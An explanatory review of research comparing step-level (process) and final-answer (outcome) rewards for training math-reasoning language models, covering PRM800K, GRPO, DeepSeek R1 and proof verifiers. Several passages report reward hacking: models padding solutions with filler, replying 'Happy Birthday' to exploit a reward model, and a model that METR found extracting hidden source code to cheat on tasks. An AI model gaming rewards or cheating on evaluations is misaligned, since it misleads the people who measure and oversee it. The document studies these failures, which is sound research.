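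The data fit that explanation but don't rule out others. The two studies also used different base models and problems of different difficulty. The base model is an unlikely cause, since step labels helped OpenAI's small models too. Difficulty is harder to dismiss, because Lightman and colleagues did all their training on MATH, and step labels add less information when most solutions are already right.

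Lee and colleagues provide some of the missing evidence. They trained a PRM and an ORM from the same starting model on PRM800K and used each to choose among 16 solutions per problem from GSM8K and MATH. The PRM did better, which suggests that a large supply of step labels can help on grade-school problems as well. But those labels came from harder problems, so the test doesn't reproduce the conditions of 2022.

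### The price of the labels

The step labels also cost far more than automatic answer checks. OpenAI measured a negative performance tax but incurred a positive development tax, in the terms that the study's co-author Jan Leike uses in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. Lightman and colleagues did not compare the two methods at equal cost, so a developer can't tell from their results whether spending the labelling budget on a larger outcome-trained system would have improved performance more.

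This objection has less force where no answer key exists. In his talk for OpenAI's forum, Lightman gave the example of a proof, which has no final number for a program to check but has steps an expert can grade. He expected these experts to become harder to find as the problems get harder.

### Newer tests of step labels

Later work confirms that step labels help some reward models choose solutions, but the advantage depends on the model's design. The reward models in OpenAI's study output a score directly. Lee and colleagues also tested generative reward models, which write out an analysis of the solution before giving a verdict. When trained on PRM800K, both generative models were better than both direct ones at choosing solutions to math problems. Of the two generative models, the one trained on outcomes did slightly better than the one trained on steps. Step labels therefore had a small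 capability cost for generative models instead of a benefit, even though the labels came from the same source.

Outside math, the case for step labels was weaker still. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test that covers 14 subjects, the direct ORM and PRM performed about equally. The generative ORM did best overall but was more than 100 times slower than the direct models. A language model had supplied the step labels for this test, and automatic labels contain errors. When Lee and colleagues deliberately corrupted labels in PRM800K, the direct PRM was highly sensitive to the errors. The tie may therefore be due as much to poor labels as to step supervision itself, although developers in fields such as law and medicine may have to rely on labels like these because expert grading is expensive.

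Longer solutions are also harder for PRMs to judge. If a PRM wrongly rejects 5% of sound steps, each independently, it will accept about 60% of sound ten-step solutions but only 8% of sound fifty-step ones. Lee and colleagues prove, under certain assumptions, that a PRM's error grows at least in proportion to the number of steps, while an ORM's error stays below a limit that does not depend on length.

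They also found that PRMs do badly on solutions that contain a wrong step but end in the right answer. Their measure counts a reward model's rejection of such a solution as a failure. That is fair if the solution later corrects its mistake, but if the right answer was luck, a user who cares about sound reasoning would want the solution rejected.

*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports a conflict between choosing right answers and finding mistakes. It compares PRMs trained on the human labels in PRM800K with PRMs trained on two kinds of automatic label. One kind comes from a language model acting as judge. The other, Monte Carlo estimation, rates a step by how often a model that continues from it reaches the right answer. When the PRMs chose among eight solutions, Monte Carlo labels gave the best average accuracy and human labels the worst.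 The ranking reversed on ProcessBench, which tests whether a PRM can find the first error. The Monte Carlo dataset was the largest, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of label type.

A developer can also use both kinds of supervision. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) tests this on MATH500, the 500 problems that Lightman and colleagues held out, using solutions from six generators. Adding outcome supervision to an existing step-trained reward model raised its average accuracy from 72.1% to 73.4%, and a new way of combining the two reached 74.4%.

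The 2023 experiment supports a negative alignment tax for one use of step supervision, choosing among a fixed model's solutions to math problems. With many expert labels, the advantage was about six points on final answers, and the small-model comparison indicates that at least some of it came from the labels themselves. Showing the same advantage for a model trained on step feedback would require an experiment that also trains the generator.

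## Step-level rewards used to train the model itself

Step feedback can still work better than final-answer feedback when a developer uses it to train the model that writes the solutions, but the evidence is weaker than for best-of-N selection. Some of the largest gains come from step scores that a program calculates from final answers, so they are little help in estimating how much capability a model loses when its training relies on human judgment. In the clearest test of human step labels alone, the step-trained model roughly matched the answer-trained one at first, but after more training it stopped solving problems.

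### From step scores to training updates

Many of these experiments use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a training algorithm introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. The model writes a group of solutions to each problem, and a reward model or an answer check scores them. GRPO then converts the score rᵢ of each solution into an advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r).

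Training makes solutions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If every solution in the group fails, they all get the same score, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. Step scores can still distinguish a failed attempt that started well from one that went wrong immediately.

DeepSeek tested an outcome version and a step version. In the outcome version, every word in a solution gets the advantage of the whole solution. In the step version, a PRM scores each step, GRPO normalises the scores across the group, and each word gets the sum of the normalised scores from its own step onwards. The step version is process supervision but is not myopic, because each word's advantage includes the scores of later steps.

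The step version did better on two benchmarks with a 1.3-billion-parameter model. DeepSeek plotted the result without stating the scores, but in *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) cite the paper when they put the gain from automatically labelled step rewards at only 1–2%. DeepSeek labelled the steps without human judges, following an earlier method, Math-Shepherd, which uses Monte Carlo estimation.

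### Why adding up step scores rewards padding

Suppose a PRM gives 0.9 to each of the four steps in a good solution, for a total of 3.6. Another solution has twelve filler steps that score 0.5 each, for a total of 6.0. Training on the sum favours the padded solution. Its first step also gets credit for everything after it, so the model learns to start solutions in ways that lead to more filler.

Averaging the scores doesn't solve the problem. If correct steps count as 1 and wrong ones as 0, a solution with three correct steps and one wrong step averages 0.75. Splitting each correct step into four trivial ones raises the average to 12/13, or 0.92, without fixing the mistake. *ScalePRM* (2025) reports this behaviour in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model from Alibaba. When the average step score made up 40% of the reward, the number of steps and the reward rose together.

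DeepSeek's normalisation offers some protection against padding. The sixteen steps in the first example average 0.6, so the good solution gets +0.3 for each step and the padded one gets −0.1, before dividing by the standard deviation. This may be partly why DeepSeek's summed scores did not ruin training. But it only deters filler that scores below average. Harmless restatements of the problem may score 0.95, and adding those would still raise the total reward.

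A model can also pad its answer with true sentences. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) describes small models trained with a checker that tested whether each sentence was faithful to a source text. The models produced faithful sentences that added no information, so the researchers had to penalize repeating earlier sentences.

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, replace the sum with the minimum. They point out that researchers who use a PRM to choose among finished solutions typically judge each solution by its worst step, so training on the sum pursues a different goal. In their method, PURE, the credit for step t is

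Gₜ = min(rₜ, …, rₙ) if t comes no later than the worst step, and 0 otherwise.

The good solution in the example now scores 0.9 and the padded one 0.5. Padding the good solution with restatements that score 0.95 leaves its score at 0.9. In practice, Cheng and colleagues approximate the minimum by giving low scores much more weight than high ones.

### Training on human step labels

Cheng and colleagues trained their PRM on PRM800K, the human step labels that OpenAI collected. They then trained three Qwen2.5 models on about 8,000 MATH problems with three kinds of reward: final answers only, step scores only, and step scores plus final answers for a tenth of the problems. These are the average scores on five math tests:

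| Model | Before training | Final answers only | Step scores only | Step scores, with answers for 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 43.8% | 45.6% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 48.3% | 49.3% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.6% | 40.3% | 43.3% |

The capability cost of using step scores alone is −1.8, −1.0 and +0.3 points. These results are close to a tie because two of the five tests have only 30 and 40 problems, so a single problem on either one moves the average by at least half a point.

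Adding a few final answers seems to help more, although most of the lead in the table's best result comes from one test. On AMC23, which has 40 problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 82.5% with the mixed reward and 60.0% with each of the other two rewards. On the remaining four tests, the model's average was only 0.6 points higher with the mixed reward than with final answers alone. For the other two models, the lead on those four tests was about 3.5 points.

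All the step-score results in the table use the minimum score. When Cheng and colleagues summed the scores instead, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's training collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 its average had fallen to around 30%, well below its starting value. The PRM gave higher scores to remarks about how to approach a problem than to faulty attempts at solving it, so the model learned to write the remarks and skip the solution.

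Using the minimum step score delayed reward hacking but did not prevent it. Around step 270, the model trained on step scores alone began to get far fewer answers right while its reward kept rising. Cheng and colleagues found that models at this stage replied with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. They blame the PRM's design, because it scores each step without information about whether more will follow. The minimum probably makes this worse, since adding a step can lower it but never raise it, which makes one harmless sentence safer than a real solution.

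The collapse happened in every run that relied only on the PRM. The table doesn't show it because it reports the best checkpoint of each run. A developer would need some final answers to see accuracy fall and go back to an earlier checkpoint, since the reward keeps rising. The near-tie therefore depends on using information about outcomes to decide when to stop training.

Training was about as stable with answers for a tenth of the problems as with answers for all of them. But answer checks can also fail. When the researchers doubled the weight of the step scores in the mixed reward, Qwen2.5-7B began writing long, repetitive solutions that the answer checker accepted, and training collapsed within five updates.

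Other researchers use final answers to limit the influence of step scores. The method in *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses step scores only as relative preferences among solutions with equally good outcomes. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) tests a stricter reward that gives credit for a right answer only if every step passes a check. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) reports that none of a wide range of step rewards, including language-model judges and rules that check intermediate values, helped at any of three model sizes.

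### Rewarding progress towards the answer

Setlur and colleagues avoid padding by changing what a step score measures. They reward a step for how much it raises the chance of reaching the right answer, whether or not the step is correct. To estimate that chance, they have a model called the prover finish the solution many times, and a program checks its answers. If μ is the prover and Q^μ is its success rate after a given step, the reward for step h is

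A^μ(h) = Q^μ(h) − Q^μ(h − 1).

A step that takes the prover's success rate from 40% to 60% earns +0.2, and one that takes it back down to 40% earns −0.2. Restating the question doesn't change the rate, so it earns about zero. Over a whole solution, these rewards add up to the final result minus the prover's initial chance of success, so extra steps can't increase the total.

Rewarding the success rate itself would again encourage padding. If a strong prover can solve a problem 90% of the time, each step that restated the problem would earn 0.9. Setlur and colleagues observed that models trained on the success rates of strong provers only rephrased the question.

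The prover must also be different from the model being trained. Ordinary reinforcement learning already compares a step's outcome with how well the model usually does from that point, so a bonus for the model's own progress repeats a signal it already gets. A very weak prover fails after any step and a very strong one succeeds after any step, so their results don't distinguish good steps from bad ones.

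A made-up example shows why a middling prover works best. Suppose a good step raises the model's own chance of success from 10% to 20%. A prover that succeeds if any of four attempts is right would go from 34% to 59%, a much larger increase. With 32 attempts, it would go only from 97% to 99.9%. When Setlur and colleagues used progress scores to guide a search for solutions, four attempts worked better than two or 32.

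The researchers then trained Google's Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion parameters on MATH. One version of each model learned only from the rewards of an outcome reward model, and the other also received a progress bonus. The bonus raised test accuracy by more than 7% in both models and made learning about six times as fast. The weaker 2-billion-parameter model was the better prover for both, so the gain did not come from imitating a stronger model.

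Step-level rewards greatly improved capability here, but the steps were not judged by humans. The progress score comes from checking final answers, and each solution still receives an outcome reward. Setlur and colleagues reject the idea that step rewards should mainly measure correctness, because a model may need trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps to find an answer. Much of the safety case for process supervision depends on rewarding only steps that a person would endorse. A progress score would also reward a step that helps the model exploit a faulty answer check, which is why MONA does not allow approval based on outcomes.

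PRIME, a 2025 method by Cui, Yuan and colleagues, needs no step labels at all. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), it derives its step rewards during training from outcome labels alone. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) tested the underlying idea. A second language model learns to tell good solutions from bad ones, and the reward for a step is based on how much more likely this model finds the step than a reference model does:

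r(step) = β log [ π_φ(step) / π_ref(step) ],

where π_φ and π_ref are the probabilities under the two models and β sets the scale. If the trained model gives a step a probability of 0.3 and the reference model gives it 0.1, the reward is β log 3, or about 1.1β. Adding real step labels brought no further improvement when the researchers used these reward models for best-of-N selection.

Cheng and colleagues list an average of 48.9% for PRIME's 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 48.3% for their own model trained on final answers. The two teams used different training recipes, so the 0.6-point difference doesn't show whether PRIME's step rewards helped. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) extends the approach to tasks without a simple right-or-wrong result by training on preferences between whole attempts, so it still doesn't use a person's judgment of each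 step.

### Rewarding steps that match a worked solution

A worked solution can supply step rewards without anyone judging the model's own steps. Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, tried this on GSM8K with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters. Their step reward was the share of the model's steps that matched a calculation in the human-written solution, with a penalty if the model's solution was more than 1.5 times as long as the human one. They trained with GRPO for 580 training steps and kept all other settings fixed.

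Step rewards gave 63.7% accuracy, compared with 53.8% for final-answer rewards, a capability cost of −10.0 points. A mixture with 90% of the weight on steps reached 61.1%, and an equal mixture reached 57.4%. Putting only 10% of the weight on steps gave 49.3%, less than final-answer rewards alone. Palandye and colleagues suggest that the two signals conflicted, but they report only one run per mixture, so chance could also explain some of this pattern.

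The reasoning, however, got worse. On 45 problems, 22% of the step-trained model's solutions were logically valid, compared with 40% for the answer-trained model and 56% before training. The step-trained model's solutions also differed more in length from the reference solutions, by 6.5 steps compared with 3.6. These results contradict the abstract, where Palandye and colleagues write that step rewards made the reasoning more valid. Rewarding the model for matching numbers from a reference solution apparently encouraged correct calculations without ensuring that they formed an argument.

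This reverses what Uesato and colleagues found, where answer feedback did as well as step feedback on final answers but worse on reasoning. It also conflicts with Havrilla and colleagues' study, which rewarded matches with reference steps on the same problems and found a near-tie. The model's very small size may be one reason, since it solves fewer problems by chance and has more to gain from frequent rewards.

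Deng, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reinforcement Learning*, use solutions from a stronger model instead. They took about 1,000 hard problems with solutions by DeepSeek-R1 and divided each solution into its numbered steps. For each exercise, the model sees the problem and the expert's earlier steps, thinks in its own words and then writes the next step. Its reward is the similarity between its step and the expert's:

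R = 2M / T,

where M is the amount of matching text and T is the combined length of the two steps. If both steps are 100 characters long and 60 characters match, R is 0.6. A badly formatted reply gets −1, and the model's thinking is not scored.

This training is myopic because it treats each step as a separate exercise. The expert has already fixed the number of steps, so the model can't pad the solution. But the expert also supplies much of the planning. Deng and colleagues found that giving the model the title of the next step, such as "Coprime Pairs", improved performance further.

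They compared the methods on competition math with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct:

| Training | Reported average |
|---|---|
| None | 24.6% |
| Imitation of the full R1 reasoning | 16.6% |
| Final-answer rewards | 24.5% |
| Similarity to the whole solution | 25.9% |
| Similarity to each step | 27.6% |
| Similarity to each step, then final-answer rewards | 28.3% |

The step-similarity method scored 3.1 points higher than final-answer rewards, a reported capability cost of −3.1 points. The reported average for the method is 27.6%, but its seven listed scores average 26.9%, which would make the cost −2.4 points. Most of the lead comes from tests with one attempt per problem. On the three tests that Deng and colleagues repeated 32 times, step similarity averages 23.9% and final-answer rewards average 23.5%.

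They also applied the method to software repair, using 5,000 successful repairs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the expert examples. When given the files to edit, their model fixed 14.8% of the problems in SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real programming issues. A model trained by imitation from the same starting point fixed 8.4%. The comparison did not include an outcome-trained model, so it doesn't measure the capability cost relative to outcome training.

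In both tasks, the model also benefits from outcome information in the expert's solutions. DeepSeek trained R1 extensively on final answers, and Deng and colleagues used only solutions that ended in the right answer and repairs that passed a check. The results show that a myopic learner can benefit from a successful expert, but they don't show how well it would do if nobody had already solved the problem.

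### Where the step scores come from

Sorting the experiments by the source of their step scores shows how little evidence there is about human judgment:

| Experiment | Source of the step scores | Final answers also rewarded | Capability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeekMath* | Success of later attempts | No | Negative, about 1–2% |
| Setlur and colleagues | Success of a prover's later attempts | Yes | Negative, more than 7% |
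| PRIME | Outcome labels on whole solutions | Yes | −0.6 points, with different recipes |
| Palandye and colleagues | Matches with human-written solutions | No | −10.0 points |
| Deng and colleagues | Similarity to an expert model's steps | No | −3.1 points as reported |
| Cheng and colleagues, steps only | Human judgments | No | −1.8 to +0.3 points |
| Cheng and colleagues, mixed | Human judgments | For 10% of problems | −5.0 to −2.7 points |

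The first three experiments derive their step scores from outcomes, so they compare two ways of using outcome information. Palandye and colleagues used human solutions, but a step that matches the last calculation in a solution usually contains the final answer, so their reward also partly reflects the outcome. Only Cheng and colleagues used human judgments of steps as the whole reward. Even those judgments were partly informed by outcomes, because OpenAI's graders could see the correct answers. *DeepSeekMath* also cites an estimate that about 20% of the PRM800K labels are wrong, so more careful labels might have produced better results.

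### What the equivalence theorem implies

Jia and colleagues offer a theoretical reason to expect no large gap. Their bound on judging a policy with inferred step rewards also leads to a training method. The developer splits the outcome data in half and uses the first half to find step rewards that add up to the observed totals. The developer then labels every step in the second half with these rewards and runs any algorithm that learns from step rewards. The trained policy falls short of the best policy by at most the algorithm's usual error plus a term on the order of the earlier bound.

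This is the sense in which outcome supervision is no harder than process supervision "up to polynomial factors in horizon". For 50 steps, the H³ in the earlier bound is 125,000, while an exponential such as 2^H is about 10¹⁵. Outcome supervision could still be much harder in practice.

Besides totals that are true sums of the step rewards, the theorem requires three things:

- The developer learns from a fixed dataset, not from new attempts that the model makes during training.
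- The correct reward function is among the candidates.
- The data include the steps that any policy under consideration might take, often enough to judge them.

If these hold, a measured gap that remains with ample data must come from the training algorithm. The algorithm can have a large effect. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, switching from the sum to the minimum with the same PRM and model raised the average score from around 30% to 49.3%, while the largest difference between step scores and final answers was 1.8 points.

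The assumption about data coverage is the hardest to meet. A model that always fails on a problem produces no successful attempts, so its outcome data can't show which steps would have worked. Setlur and colleagues expect step rewards to help most on these problems, and Deng and colleagues chose hard problems for the same reason. Jia and colleagues leave training on new attempts to future work.

The bound is useful when many paths lead through the same situation, because a learner can then compare what happens before and after it. But when a language model writes a solution, each situation includes all the text so far, so only one path leads to it. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that covering individual steps then becomes almost the same as covering whole solutions, which may take exponentially more data. Process supervision needs the same coverage, so it remains comparable to outcome supervision,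 but the guarantee for either may be too weak to be useful.

Jia and colleagues also support progress scores with a proof that rewarding progress under any prover leads to the same best policy as rewarding outcomes, if the scores are exact and training considers the whole sequence. Rewarding the prover's success rate can instead lead to a policy that loses at least a third of the maximum reward. This matches the behavior of the models that learned to rephrase the question.

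### Faster learning or a better final model

If every prover leads to the same best policy, the choice of prover can only affect how quickly training gets there. Cheng and colleagues' results also seem to show a gain in speed. On the 500 held-out MATH problems, training with the PRM matched the accuracy of final-answer training in about 30% as many training steps, but step scores alone led to a similar final accuracy. Step scores would therefore add little for a developer who can complete the longer run. If the developer has to stop earlier, the model trained with step scores would be more accurate, which is a negative capability cost.

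Setlur and colleagues measured a gain in both. Their sixfold speed-up counts only the samples needed for reinforcement learning, not the prover's additional attempts to produce the step labels. They also measured how often at least one of N attempts was right. The model trained with progress rewards scored more than 7% higher than the outcome-trained model for every N up to 128. With 64 or more attempts, the outcome-trained model did worse than it had before reinforcement learning, perhaps because its attempts had become too similar.

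The model with progress rewards also solved more of the hard problems that the earlier model had failed to solve in 256 attempts. This is better evidence of new ability than a faster rise in average accuracy. By contrast, *DeepSeekMath* reports that its reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of majority voting but not the chance that at least one of several attempts was right.

Palandye and colleagues stopped both kinds of training after 580 steps, so the ten-point difference they found could reflect faster learning, a higher final level, or both. The models in these controlled comparisons had at most 9 billion parameters, and Cheng and colleagues trained theirs for at most 1,000 steps. DeepSeek, working at a much larger scale, reported that it tried process reward models without success while developing R1.

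## Reasoning models trained on final answers

DeepSeek's R1-Zero, released in January 2025, learned to solve contest math with rewards only for right answers and correct formatting. Its developers reported that they had abandoned process reward models, which score individual reasoning steps. R1-Zero's success shows that answer rewards are practical at a large scale when a program can check the answers. DeepSeek published no scores for a model trained with step feedback, so the results don't show how much capability a developer would lose by using it.

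### How DeepSeek trained R1-Zero

In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a language model with 671 billion parameters, and gave it no worked solutions to imitate. They used a short template to instruct the model to write its reasoning and then its answer, each between its own markers. They included no advice on how to reason because they wanted to see which methods the model would develop on its own.

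For each problem, the model wrote a group of solutions, and a program scored them by fixed rules, without anyone labelling the steps. For math problems, the program compared the final answer with a reference answer, and for programming problems, it ran the code against a set of tests. The model also received a reward for putting its reasoning between the right markers.

GRPO then compared the solutions within each group. If 4 of 16 solutions are right and all 16 are correctly formatted, the right ones each get an advantage of about +1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6. If only one is right, it gets about +3.9 and the others about −0.3, so a rare success has a large effect on the model.

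GRPO also limits how far one update can move the model and penalises drift from a reference copy. Guo and colleagues periodically replaced the reference copy, so over thousands of updates the model could move far from where it began, which best-of-N selection does not allow.

On the 2024 AIME, a contest for strong American high-school students, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised it to 86.7%. On the 500 MATH problems held out by Lightman and colleagues, R1-Zero answered 95.9% correctly in single attempts, while their PRM reached 78.2% by choosing among 1,860 attempts per problem. These results show that a model trained with answer rewards can reach high accuracy on such problems, but the gap can't be attributed to the kind of feedback because DeepSeek started from a newer base model.

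R1-Zero's solutions grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands during training. The model began to recheck its earlier steps and try other approaches when one failed. In one example, an intermediate version was squaring both sides of an equation when it broke off with "Wait, wait" and re-examined its work. Training did not reward this behaviour directly, but it became more common because solutions that contained it were more likely to end in the right answer.

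R1-Zero's reasoning was also hard to read and sometimes switched between languages. For R1, the version intended for users, DeepSeek first trained the base model to imitate thousands of readable solutions, then added a reward for the share of words in the target language. DeepSeek found that this reward made performance slightly worse, which is a small capability cost for more readable reasoning. The reward depended only on the language of the steps, not on whether they were sound.

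R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME, 8.8 points more than R1-Zero. In the later version of the paper, published in *Nature*, R1-Zero scored 77.9% and R1 again scored 79.8%, according to a press release from Nature Asia. That 1.9-point gap is less than one problem on a 30-problem test, so training with answer rewards alone produced nearly the same AIME score as DeepSeek's longer procedure.

### Why DeepSeek dropped process reward models

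One of the three reasons Guo and colleagues give for abandoning PRMs is that a step is hard to define in general reasoning. Lightman and colleagues avoided this problem by training their generator to put each step on its own line. But a reasoning model's solution may include several abandoned approaches, and a developer has to decide whether to count each one as a single step, several steps or none.

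Another reason is that steps are hard to judge. Automatic labels may be unreliable, and people can't label enough steps for large-scale training. Long reasoning makes this harder because a model may make a sign error early on and correct it two pages later. A grader who stops at the first mistake would reject the whole solution, including the correction the developer wants the model to learn.

The last reason is reward hacking, which Guo and colleagues consider inevitable once a learned PRM supplies the reward. The developer can retrain the PRM as the model learns to exploit it, but this takes more compute and complicates training.

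This last objection applies to learned outcome reward models as well as to step feedback, so Guo and colleagues didn't use one for R1-Zero either. They relied instead on a fixed rule that compares answers or runs tests. In the final stage of R1's training, however, they used learned reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness, where no such rule exists.

Guo and colleagues found that their PRM was good at ranking finished solutions and guiding a search. In reinforcement learning, however, its benefits were too small to justify the extra computing power. This fits the earlier evidence, in which step feedback had its clearest advantage in best-of-N selection. They add that their failure doesn't mean PRMs can't produce good reasoning models.

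The collapses in Cheng and colleagues' controlled experiments support DeepSeek's warning about exploitation, but the near-tie before the collapses is no reason to think that step scores are useless.

DeepSeek's own comparison of two training algorithms bears on how hard it is to score unfinished reasoning. The older algorithm, PPO, trains a second network called a value model to predict the final reward from a partial solution. If V is its prediction and r is the reward, the credit for the token at position t is

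Aₜ = Σ λˡ (rₜ₊ₗ + Vₜ₊ₗ₊₁ − Vₜ₊ₗ), summed over l = 0, 1, 2, … to the end of the solution,

when later rewards count in full. The setting λ determines how much the credit depends on the value model's predictions. At λ = 1, the predictions in between cancel out, leaving the final reward minus Vₜ. At λ = 0.95, the final result has a weight of only 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.006, for a token 100 places before the end. The credit for that token then depends almost entirely on predictions about unfinished solutions.

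Guo and colleagues compared PPO with GRPO on MATH, using a 16-billion-parameter model. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at λ = 0.95 and nearly as well at λ = 1, so relying on scores for partial solutions hurt performance. They explain that when a model often revises its work, the final reward is hard to predict from the first part of a solution. This supports their doubts about step scores only indirectly, because a value model learns from outcomes to predict success, while a process reward model trained on human labels judges whether the steps are correct.

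The researchers had a similar problem with Monte Carlo tree search, the method behind AlphaGo. It explores many continuations and uses a value model to choose which to pursue. Text has far more possible continuations than a board game, and the researchers struggled to train a value model good enough to guide the search. They concluded that tree search can help a finished model find answers but is hard to use to improve the model over repeated rounds of training.

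### What the popularity of answer rewards shows

The rise from 15.6% to 71.0% is the difference between the base model and the same model after outcome reinforcement learning. Measuring how much capability a model loses when trained with process supervision instead would also require the base model's score after equally serious training on step feedback, which DeepSeek did not publish.

Cost is enough to explain why a developer would choose answer rewards. DeepSeek trained R1's reasoning on about 80,000 problems in math, programming, science and logic, all of which a program could check. A hypothetical training run with 5,000 updates and 512 solutions per update would produce 2.56 million solutions, and a program could check their final answers for almost nothing. PRM800K has about 11 human judgments per solution. At that rate, grading all the solutions would take about 28 million judgments,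 35 times as many as OpenAI collected. R1-Zero's solutions are also much longer than the ones OpenAI's graders read.

The developer could instead train a process reward model on a sample of human judgments, but would have to prevent reward hacking. Even if human step feedback taught the model more per solution, answer rewards could still produce a better model for the same money. The popularity of answer rewards is therefore strong evidence of a development tax on step feedback, but weak evidence of a performance tax.

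The number of developers who use answer rewards is also a poor guide, because their decisions were not independent. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* quotes an outside researcher who calls R1 "quite influential" in 2025. If ten laboratories adopt a method because one described it in detail, their choices don't amount to ten separate tests of the alternative.

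DeepSeek's decision to drop PRMs is some evidence against them. The company had no obvious reason to want them to fail, and its earlier *DeepSeekMath* experiment had favoured step scores with a 1.3-billion-parameter model. Its decision to drop them in a far larger project suggests that their advantage shrank with scale or that their problems grew, but it is impossible to tell which without scores from the attempt.

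The choice of tasks also favoured answer rewards. Guo and colleagues left mathematical proofs out of R1's training data because proofs are hard to verify. R1's results therefore provide little evidence about tasks where the reasoning itself is the desired output.

### Grading whole proofs

Ten months after R1, DeepSeek turned to proofs, which it had left out of that work. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) argue that rewarding final answers has a basic limit, because a right answer doesn't show that the reasoning was right. They report that models trained this way still often write invalid proofs and often accept flawed proofs as correct.

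Their remedy was to train a language model, the verifier, to judge complete proofs. They collected 17,503 contest problems that ask for a proof and had a model write solutions and refine them over several rounds. Mathematicians gave a sample of the proofs one of three scores:

- 1 for a complete and rigorous proof.
- 0.5 for a proof with sound overall logic but minor errors or missing details.
- 0 for a proof with a fatal error or gap.

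The verifier reads a proof, describes any problems it finds and predicts the score. If the experts' score is s and the verifier's is s′, its reward is

1 − |s′ − s|,

provided that it follows the required format. A verifier that gives 0.5 to a fatally flawed proof therefore earns 0.5.

This reward had the same weakness as rewarding final answers, because the verifier could predict the right score while reporting mistakes that weren't in the proof. Shao and colleagues therefore trained another model, again using expert ratings, to check whether the reported problems were real and justified the score. They multiplied the verifier's reward by this model's rating. The average quality of the verifier's analyses, as measured by the checking model, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's score predictions stayed equally accurate. In this small comparison, supervising the reasoning as well as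 the result caused little or no loss of capability.

The researchers then trained a proof-writing model with the verifier's scores as rewards. The model also had to assess its own proof, for a total reward of

R = 0.76 s + 0.24 (1 − |s′ − s|) m,

where s is now the verifier's score, s′ is the model's own score and m rates the quality of its self-assessment. Suppose the proof has a fatal error, so that s is 0. If the model claims a perfect proof, it earns nothing. If it correctly identifies the error, it earns 0.24. A rigorous proof with an accurate self-assessment earns the full 1. The model therefore does best by finding its mistakes and fixing them before it submits the proof.

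As the writing model improved, its remaining errors became harder to detect, so Shao and colleagues kept retraining the verifier. To label each new proof, they had the verifier examine it many times and used further checks to discard invented problems. The label was the lowest score that enough valid analyses supported. In the last two rounds, this process completely replaced human labelling. They report that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgment.

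With a large amount of computing power at test time, the final model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition, it scored 118 out of 120, compared with 90 for the best human participant. It began with 64 proofs per problem and used the verifier's comments to revise the best ones for up to 16 rounds. Mathematicians graded its final proofs, so these scores don't depend on the verifier's grading.

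These results weaken the claim that learned judges of reasoning are too easy to exploit. DeepSeek kept its judge useful by retraining it repeatedly, which the R1 team had wanted to avoid. The method worked on tasks where rewarding final answers wasn't an option.

These results still don't give a capability cost, because Shao and colleagues didn't train a matching model on final answers. Their model did better than GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 proof problems without revision, but those systems differ in many other ways. DeepSeek's verifier also marked the proofs, which favours a model trained to score well with it. Each proof gets a single score, so the experiment supports rewarding sound reasoning but doesn't show any benefit from locating the faulty step. That score is closer to the whole-solution labels in Lightman and colleagues' small-model experiment than to their step labels.

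### Scores that include cheating

A final-answer check can also be exploited, because it gives the same reward to a model that solves a task and a model that finds the expected answer in a hidden file. If training rewards finding answers this way, later scores may overstate how well the model can solve tasks.

METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems, ran into this problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected rate of cheating of any public model that METR had tested with its standard agent software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's estimate depended almost entirely on how it scored such attempts:

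| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the tests' reliable range |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure underestimates a model that could have solved the task honestly, while counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding these attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most. METR judged from other benchmarks and the general trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models in software and research tasks.

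The choice of how to score cheating attempts could reverse the sign of a capability cost. If a step-supervised version of the same model never cheated and had a time horizon of 20 hours, it would look more capable than the original by METR's standard method, with a capability cost of −8.7 hours. It would look less capable if the original's cheating attempts were discarded (+51 hours) or counted as successes (more than +250 hours).

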